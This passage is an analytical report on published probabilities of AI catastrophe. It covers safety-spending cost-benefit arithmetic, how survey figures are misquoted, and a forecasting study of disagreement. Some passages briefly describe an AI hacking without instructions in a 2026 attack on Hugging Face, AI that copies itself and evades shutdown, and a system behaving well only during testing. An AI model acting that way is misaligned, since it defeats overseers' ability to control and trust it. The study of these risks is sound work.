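On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on the AI measures alone breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is 0.15% of the AI risk on Ord's estimate and about 3% on the superforecasters'. A well-run research programme could plausibly achieve either. This supports spending about $1 billion a year on AI safety, but nothing close to the 15.8% of GDP that Jones's model recommends.

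### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI, but her comparison with asteroid defence challenges Shulman and Thornley as well as Jones. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that deflects one also protects the rest of the world.

Governments are willing to publish a probability for the collapse of civilisation when the science supports one, as they do for asteroids. Using a NASA planning document, Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an impact that might cause civilisation to collapse at about 1 in 700,000, and of one that causes mass casualties in a single region at about 1 in 20,000. The superforecasters' estimate for AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is more than 30 times the figure for an impact that might cause collapse.

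Knowing the probability of an asteroid strike hasn't led to high spending. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby asteroids 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began only in 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier's figure of about $0.75 million per American life depends on her guess that this work has permanently halved the danger.

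If that were the right value for AI policy too, the probability of catastrophe would matter for much smaller programmes. To pass, the $1 billion rule would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 255,000, which is less than 1% of the risk at the researchers' 5% but 8% at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Shulman and Thornley's whole package would fail whether it cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points (worth about $69 billion) or 0.5 (about $346 billion). At a discount rate of 3% instead of 7%, the larger cut would be worth about $510 billion and the package would pass. The $10 billion for AI safety would have to remove 1.4% of the risk at Ord's 10%, but about 30% at the superforecasters' figure, which few people would expect from a research programme of that size.

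However, the government may value a life at more than it paid to save one, just as someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm would probably have paid more for it. Chevalier treats $0.75 million as the government's limit because she assumes that further spending would have kept reducing the danger at the same rate, so a government that valued lives more highly would have bought more protection. She accepts that each extra dollar may achieve less than the last. In that case, the next life saved would have cost more than $0.75 million, and stopping there would be consistent with a higher valuation.

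Governments may also spend less than their citizens want. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it at all. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries contribute almost nothing, perhaps because they expect the United States to protect them. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, since a country that holds back also gives up immediate profits.

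This evidence is consistent with Shulman and Thornley's complaint that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but it casts doubt on their hope that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a politically realistic way to change that. The asteroid programme had a measured risk, a technology that works and strong public support, and it still received far less than the standard value of a life would justify. AI safety has neither a measured risk nor a technology that works, and Chevalier doubts that the public can tell whether policymakers are spending enough when the probability of disaster is subjective. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had maintained spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets but reduced spending on the risks of AI.

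## How campaigners and their opponents cite the figures

Governments have mostly left the probability of AI catastrophe out of their assessments, but campaigners, journalists and critics of regulation quote it frequently. They often omit details that change its meaning, such as the period it covers or whether it includes disasters short of human extinction. People trying to correct such claims have made similar mistakes.

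### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known claim comes from "The AI Dilemma", a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology. The talk is unrelated to Jones's paper of a similar name. The first takeaway in the Center's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) is that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI. According to a transcript on The Singju Post, the speakers compared this to boarding a plane after half of its engineers had warned of a 10% chance that everybody on it would go down.

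Harris and Raskin's figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The survey's question about loss of control covered both extinction and similarly severe disempowerment, and 81 of the 162 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%. Harris and Raskin cited the numbers correctly but left out disempowerment. A researcher who expected people to survive under the permanent control of machines would also have given a high answer.

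The survey's organisers were the first to shorten the wording. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) announced the results as the chance of "human extinction" and put the full wording in footnotes. In her later FAQ for AI Impacts, she concedes that the phrase "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents commented on other kinds of disaster, and she sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability they gave.

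Critics published corrections in spring 2023. Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and asked the New York Times and Time to correct opinion pieces that had repeated it. The New York Times piece, by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, mentioned "over 700 top academics", but the survey's 738 respondents included everyone who had answered any part of it. The journalist Mathias Sundin objected in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted had answered the question, which he called a response rate of 4%.

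Both critics make too much of the small number of answers. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each participant a random selection of the questions, so most of the 738 never saw this one. The relevant response rate is the 17% for the whole survey. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so among people willing to take part, the share who would give a probability of at least 10% is between 42% and 58%. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question, and 51% gave at least 10%.

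Weiss-Blatt also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's count of 81 people and says it is a stretch to turn them into half of all AI researchers. But the 81 were half of the 162 respondents, and surveys use a sample to estimate the views of a larger group. If 500 of the 1,000 voters in a poll support a candidate, people conclude that about half of all voters support her.

The critics have a stronger case when they ask who counts as an AI researcher. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, but Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that it still left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

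Some of Weiss-Blatt's other objections are weaker now. She pointed out that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey, but one had already published the almost identical 2016 survey, and one has since published the 2023 survey. She also objected that AI Impacts received its money through Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Grace had sent the 2022 invitations under different names and logos, including the institute's, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, although she says this wasn't a careful experiment. This is some evidence that the institute's name didn't attract worried researchers, but it can't show whether the organisers' views influenced the questions.

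The Center's page still carried the claim in March 2026, without a correction.

Sundin also criticises the plane comparison. Nobody has built a superintelligence or knows how to, so he thinks asking about its dangers is like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. A bigger problem is that the comparison works equally well with almost any published figure. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, one flight in 263 would crash, and hardly anyone would board. The comparison also leaves out what people might gain from AI, which is why Bostrom prefers to compare AI to risky heart surgery.

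### One set of answers, several headlines

Writers can describe the same survey answers as alarming or reassuring without saying anything false. The table summarises the probability respondents in 2022 gave to AI's long-run effect being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

| Summary of the answers | Figure |
|---|---|
| Median probability | 5% |
| Mean probability | 14% |
| Respondents who gave at least 10% | 48% |
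| Respondents who gave at least 50% | 9% |
| Respondents who gave 0% | 25% |

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites the 48% figure on a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. The page quotes the survey question, so it is more accurate than Harris and Raskin's talk. But the book came out in 2025, after the much larger 2023 survey had put the same share at 38%. The page also calls the respondents conference attendees, as Weiss-Blatt does, but AI Impacts chose them because they had published papers at the conferences.

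Sundin prefers the 9% figure. He compares it with the 20% who gave at least a 50% chance to an "extremely good" outcome, and concludes that twice as many researchers believed in a good outcome as in a bad one. His count leaves out anyone who put the chance of disaster at 40%, which is still a high estimate. He adds that the survey is too weak to support sweeping conclusions in either direction.

News reports on the 2023 survey made more basic errors. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* says leading AI scientists see a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median for AI advances in general, and the median for loss of control, which Gizmodo describes, was 10%.

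IFLScience calls the 5% a mean, but the mean was 16.2%. An economist who relied on the article would value every safety measure at less than a third of what the actual mean implies. The article also quotes the researchers' statement that, on one wording of the question, 51.4% of respondents "estimated a greater than 10 percent chance". That can't be right, because the median for that wording was 10%, so at most half of respondents can have given a higher figure. The 51.4% gave at least 10%, and many of them presumably gave exactly 10%.

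The BroBible headline *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* leaves out the 10%. This sounds more frightening than the original claim, but taken literally it understates how many researchers thought such an outcome was possible, since three quarters of the 2022 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 0% chance.

### The September 2026 debate

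On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within about two days, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly backed him and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

The two deadlines differ by about six years, though they sound alike. If Hubinger's 10% is spread evenly over ten years, about 4% falls before the end of 2030. On that assumption, combining his 10% with Coxon's deadline would more than double the risk for those years. Hubinger may think the danger comes early, but his figure alone doesn't show that.

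Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that influential people in AI have held views like Hubinger's for years. It lists Hinton's 10–20% and Musk's figure of up to 20% alongside Amodei's 25%, which isn't limited to extinction. Axios leaves out the period Hinton's estimate covers, which *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives as three decades. Spread evenly over that period, Hinton's estimate is about 3.5–7% a decade, which is lower than Hubinger's.

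A companion article, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), makes the opposite mistake. It says researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that AI would kill humanity in the next decade. "Non-zero" could mean one in a billion, but Hubinger had said the chance was more than one in ten.

Axios also observes that people inside an AI company may use a 10% estimate to say that nobody knows what an unprecedented technology will do, while the public is more likely to hear it as a safety engineer's warning about a particular machine. The expected loss is the same under either reading. But an estimate that expresses ignorance should change a great deal as evidence comes in, and people who quote it as a finding rarely mention that.

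Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, understate their case when they quote an overall probability of catastrophe, because that figure also counts futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who has joined OpenAI's board, avoided this by making his warning conditional. He expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment (ways of making AI do what people intend), and says that most people could then die. The warning includes no overall probability, and a campaigner who quoted it without the condition would turn it into a prediction.

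### Selective use of the low estimates

Opponents of regulation can also choose convenient numbers, such as quoting the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate to show that the danger is small and leaving out that it covers only the near-total extinction of humanity. The same superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 2.13%, and those who answered the follow-up survey gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. They also wanted to spend more money on AI safety, so citing them as a reason to do nothing misrepresents their views.

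Quoting only one end of the estimates is even more misleading. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these two figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to show that estimates differ at least a hundredfold. They also give the medians, which differ by a factor of eight. Comparing the high end of one group with the low end of the other makes the disagreement look much larger.

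Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that stating a high probability has become a way for people in AI safety to show commitment to the cause. If they are right, some of those people may publicly state higher probabilities than they privately believe. Sceptics could likewise understate their estimates to show which side they are on. Anonymous surveys are less prone to this problem than interviews, which is one reason to prefer them to lists of famous people's estimates.

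People also draw opposite conclusions from the disagreement among experts. Narayanan and Kapoor begin their essay with that disagreement and go on to reject using any of the numbers. Yoshua Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee (in testimony published by openparliament.ca) that nobody has a crystal ball, and that because researchers disagree about which future is likely, governments should invest in understanding the possibilities and avoiding the catastrophic ones.

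Bengio is right that disagreement among experts doesn't show the risk is low, but it doesn't show the risk is high either. If half of the experts say 0% and half say 10%, a government with no reason to prefer either group should act on 5%. A campaigner who quotes only the 10% group is hiding the disagreement. Snoswell and colleagues handle this better by giving Hinton's estimate with the period it covers and then saying there is no consensus.

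### Optimists at 15% and 20%

Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, put the probability of AI catastrophe at 15% and presented that as optimistic. Her figure is below the 50% or more that the most pessimistic specialists give, but it is three times the median researcher's 5% in the 2023 survey. At 15%, the $1,000 safety programme in the opening example would be worth $15,000 per person. A government that accepted Khan's figure would have good reason to treat AI as one of the gravest dangers it faced.

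In February 2025 Elon Musk said a good outcome from AI was about 80% likely, with "only 20% chance of annihilation". The next month, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity, he answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years. The campaign group ControlAI includes both remarks in *AI Industry Leaders*, its online collection of quotations, where the first reads as a warning although Musk meant it to reassure.

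Audiences may not attach a stable meaning to such numbers. In the experiment by Karger and colleagues, a different answer format and a few examples of rare events lowered the public's estimates of the chance of extinction nearly a millionfold. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people tend to trust a number more than a description, because probabilities usually come from a tested method. If both points apply to news readers, a headline figure may persuade them that someone has measured the danger while leaving them unsure how large it is.

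### When an assumption is conservative

Jones calls his assumed probability of 1% relatively conservative. An assumption is conservative if it makes the author's conclusion harder to reach. A low probability is therefore conservative in an argument for spending on safety, because anyone who believes in a higher one has at least as much reason to spend. In an argument for going ahead with AI, the conservative assumption is a high probability, because a low one makes the conclusion easier to reach.

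An advocate of rapid development might assume a 1% risk and call it cautious, but with γ at 2 and no medical benefits, Jones's cutoff is 4.9%, so the low figure favours going ahead. A cautious argument would show that going ahead is still better at 25%, as it is in Jones's examples in which AI halves the death rate. Likewise, a cautious argument for a pause would show that it is worthwhile at 5% or less, and not only at 75%.

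The other inputs also affect the result. Jones assumes a probability of 1%, lower than the researchers' 5%, but his calculation seems to count ten years of spending as one. That would favour spending by a factor of ten, which would more than offset the lower probability.

Opponents who test a proposal only at the lowest published figure haven't shown that it is a waste of money. A programme that fails at 0.38% may still be an excellent investment for someone who believes the probability is 5%, as the $1,000 programme is. A low figure can settle the question only when the programme passes, because a programme worth its cost at 0.38% is worth its cost to nearly everyone.

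Some analysts use the median expert's answer, which seems neutral because as many experts are above it as below. But expected losses depend on how far above the median the worried experts are, which the median doesn't show. Others give a range, which is more honest if readers can tell what it covers. Grace summarised the 2022 results as "5–10%", but 5% and 10% were the median answers to two wordings of one question. On the related long-run question, a quarter of respondents gave 0% and 9% gave at least 50%. An analyst who uses a range should cover the opinions that matter to the decision and report the resulting recommendation at each end.

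### What a fair citation contains

A fair citation gives the group, the year, the event, the period, and whether the number is a median, a mean or a share of people. It also includes any assumption behind the estimate, such as that someone builds superintelligence. For a survey, it also gives the response rate and the number of people who answered the particular question.

In one sentence, Harris and Raskin could have said that half of 162 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance that humans would fail to control AI and would die out or permanently lose power. In print, they could have added that the question set no time limit, that 17% of the people contacted took part, and that the median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general.

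A sceptic could cite 2022 forecasts in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity. Anyone who uses either side's figures to argue for or against a particular law also has to say how much of the risk the law would remove.

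## What better estimates would be worth

A government unsure which published probability to believe could pay for research such as larger forecasting studies or more testing of AI systems before it makes a decision. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before deciding. This value is zero if no possible finding would change the decision.

Suppose a minister thinks the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.38%, 5% or 50%. On average, the $1,000 safety programme in the opening example is worth far more than it costs, so the minister should fund it. Learning that 5% or 50% is right wouldn't change that decision. Learning that 0.38% is right would, because the programme would then be worth only $380 per person, and not funding it would save the other $620. There is a one-in-three chance of that, so knowing the right figure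 in advance is worth about $207 per person, or $70 billion for the United States.

### Information about whether to go ahead

The same minister must now decide whether to allow advanced AI at all. If AI raises growth but doesn't improve health, and the utility curvature, γ, is 2, Jones's cutoff is 4.9%. The three estimates average 18.5%, so the minister should stop AI. If the total welfare of a future with successful AI is 100, a future without AI is worth 95.1, and going ahead at a risk of 0.38% is worth 99.6. Learning that 0.38% is right would bring a gain of 4.5, and a one-in-three chance of that gain is worth 1.5. In Jones's model, a gain of 1.5 equals about ten months of life per person at today's average consumption.

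If the minister had already ruled out 0.38%, learning whether 5% or 50% was right would be worth nothing, since both are above the cutoff. If all three figures are still possible, ruling out 50% is very useful, because the other two average 2.7%, which is low enough to go ahead. Learning only whether 50% is right is worth 1.46, almost as much as learning the exact figure, because 5% is so close to the cutoff that both choices are about equally good.

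Research can also be wrong. Suppose a study tests whether the 50% estimate is right and has a one-in-ten chance of error either way. If it finds that the pessimists are wrong, the average risk falls only to 5.2% and the minister should still stop AI, so the study is worthless for this decision. If the chance of error is one in twenty, the same finding lowers the average risk to 3.9%, which is low enough to change the decision, and the study is worth about 0.6.

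These values change if AI would also halve the death rate. The cutoff is then 29%, so the minister should go ahead unless 50% turns out to be right. Learning the right figure is worth 7% of the welfare that successful AI would bring, or about five years of life per person. Even a study that is wrong one time in ten is worth 4.5%. But distinguishing 0.38% from 5% is worth nothing, since the minister should go ahead in either case.

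If the minister is also unsure whether AI would halve the death rate, and puts the chance at 50%, the cutoff is 18.7%. The average risk of 18.5% is just below it, so the minister is nearly indifferent. Learning the probability of catastrophe is then worth about seven years of life per person, and learning whether AI would halve the death rate is worth nearly four.

### Information about how much to spend

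In Jones's spending model, a better estimate of the risk can improve the size of the budget even when it doesn't change whether to spend at all. When all ten years of spending are counted, the model recommends spending only if the risk is above about 2.4%, and the recommended budget rises quickly just above that threshold.

| Two equally likely risks | Value of learning which is right, per person |
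|---|---|
| 0.38% or 1% | Nothing |
| 1% or 4% | About five weeks of consumption |
| 23.5% or 26.5% | About one day of consumption |

The last two rows both involve a difference of three percentage points, but the information is worth far more near the threshold, because at a risk of around 25% the government would spend about a quarter of GDP either way. Information is also worth more when the range of possible risks is wider. If 0.38%, 5% and 50% are equally likely, learning which is correct is worth about 1.6 years of consumption per person.

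### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out what evidence would change people's estimates. The project brought together two groups of 11 people who disagreed strongly with the other group. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and researchers with broader interests who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

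Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants discussed their forecasts online, and each had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. In a final survey, both groups summarised the other side's main arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

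| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was still below the lowest in the worried group. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so only part of the small convergence came from the discussions. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a peer-reviewed article on the project in the journal Risk Analysis, describes its subject as the limits of adversarial collaboration, or joint research by people who disagree.

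### Which questions would change their estimates

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds, nearly all of them by 2030. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and an hour on each of four, some of which repeated one of the 33. They estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give to a catastrophe if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the probability of catastrophe each person should give if the event didn't happen.

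The table shows the median answers for some of the most informative questions. A negative number in the last column means the answer would be expected to widen the gap between a typical pair of participants, one from each group.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (worried) | Catastrophe if it happens (worried) | Chance (sceptics) | Catastrophe if it happens (sceptics) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
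| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% | 5.4% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% | −10.3% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% | 2.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% | −2.0% |
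| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.20% | 2.0% |

Some much-discussed events would not have changed the typical participant's estimate in either group. These included US growth averaging 4% a year to 2030 and a law requiring companies to test AI before releasing it. Participants disagreed about what very fast growth would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them.

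The METR question reduced the disagreement between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a worried participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to only 0.22%. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change. The gap between them would grow to about 30 percentage points in the first case and shrink to about 19 in the second.

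The organisers calculated the expected gap by first combining the pair's estimates of how likely METR was to find these abilities. They took the geometric mean of the odds, which turned 15% and 31.5% into 22.2%. They report that the gap would shrink by 5.35%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. They got that percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, but averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points.

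Even this small improvement depends on whose forecast one uses. With Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because her estimate should not change on average and Blake's hardly changes. With Blake's forecast of 15%, the gap falls to about 20.9 points. Answering the question would bring them closer mainly if Blake is right that METR is unlikely to find anything, because Yael would then become less worried.

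Questions like these can be informative without affecting policy. In the worried group, the best question was about 5% as informative for the median participant as knowing whether a catastrophe would happen. In the sceptical group, it was about 10% as informative. Under Jones's 4.9% cutoff, a person with the worried group's median answers would switch from stopping AI to going ahead if experts agreed on a way to make it safe, but not if the named researchers halved their estimates. Since agreement has only a 5% chance, learning whether experts will agree is worth about 0.14% of the welfare successful AI would bring.

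None of the events would raise the median sceptic's estimate above 1.5%, so none would persuade that person to stop AI. But one could justify the $1,000 safety programme. If AI caused two disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3% and the programme would be worth $1,300. This has a 0.25% chance of happening, so knowing in advance whether it will is worth about 75 cents per person, or about $250 million for the United States.

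### What the 2026 incidents could settle

Nearly all of the questions run until 2030, and the one about very fast growth runs until 2070. An event can resolve most of them as "yes" early, but they can't resolve as "no" before their end dates. The question about a developer disabling an AI system is the closest match to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It requires the system to have cost at least $10 million, and it lists hacking without instructions as a form of power-seeking. OpenAI stopped the agents involved, but that may not count as disabling the AI system behind them.

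If it did count, the medians in the table imply that the worried group would move to 30% and the sceptics to 0.20%, leaving a wider gap than at the end of the project.

The attack doesn't settle the METR question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can copy itself, obtain resources and evade shutdown in real conditions. The question's wording is also ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked whether evading shutdown meant that copies could restart one another, or that a system could break into secure computing centres. The reader thought breaking in would be much harder for the most advanced models, because they need specialised hardware.

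An alarming incident does not necessarily raise estimates of catastrophe. In 2023 the worried participants first spent about ten minutes on the question about two escalating AI disasters, and their median estimate of catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a very similar question, their median was 17%, below their starting estimate, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A disaster could mean that AI is more dangerous than people thought, or it could lead governments to act in time. The policy response to GPT-4 had already lowered several estimates, including one that fell from 60% to 30%.

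Showing that the 2026 incidents changed someone's estimate requires that person's answers to the same question before and after the incidents. The AI Futures Project's hypothetical 75% and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% both appeared after the Hugging Face attack, but on their own they don't show a change. The Forecasting Research Institute could measure the effect with its regular panel by repeating a question it asked before July.

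### Waiting for better evidence

Governments can also learn by waiting. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) modelled the gradual adoption of technologies like AI that could bring large benefits and large harms. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones summarises their finding that delaying adoption can be best if the harms are partly irreversible. Extinction can't be undone, but a government that delays can still adopt the technology later if the evidence is reassuring.

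In the example where AI brings only growth, the minister should stop AI on present evidence but can reverse that decision later. If learning the right probability takes a year, the information loses only about 4% of its value, because AI's benefits start a year later. If learning it takes ten years, the information loses about a third of its value.

Delay does more harm when AI would also halve the death rate, because the minister would otherwise go ahead immediately. By a rough calculation in Jones's model, a year's delay that taught the minister nothing would lose the equivalent of two and a half months of life per person, while one that revealed the right probability would bring a net gain of about five years. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 4% chance of revealing which of the three probabilities is right.

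That is a low bar, but the calculation assumes that nobody else builds the AI in the meantime and that the evidence settles the question completely. The 2023 participants didn't expect evidence to be that decisive. The METR question was more than seven years from closing, and its answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. A government that waits should expect partial evidence, which may not be enough to change its decision.

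### Evidence that comes too late or persuades only one side

Much of the disagreement is about when the danger will come. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected that in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Their definition of a very bad outcome was broader than existential catastrophe and included a halving of the population and very low human wellbeing.

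Little that happens by 2030 can settle the dispute if the sceptics are right, and decisive evidence for the worried group's view may arrive after companies have built a system that nobody can stop. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, but a demonstration strong enough to convince them might itself be a disaster. Controlled tests could provide some evidence earlier, unless the system behaved well only during testing.

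The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments usually go wrong somewhere. Worried participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived, and thought that many things would have to go right for people to survive alongside a more intelligent AI. Among the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people who reasoned as they did would change their minds. Most sceptics said they wouldn't change their estimates if leading AI safety researchers became much less worried.

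Better estimates also matter less to people who would support the same policy at any probability in the disputed range. One sceptic, quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute, thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Treating the two alike is reasonable when deciding whether to take the danger seriously, but not when setting a budget, because the recommended spending in Jones's model is very different at 1% and 25%.
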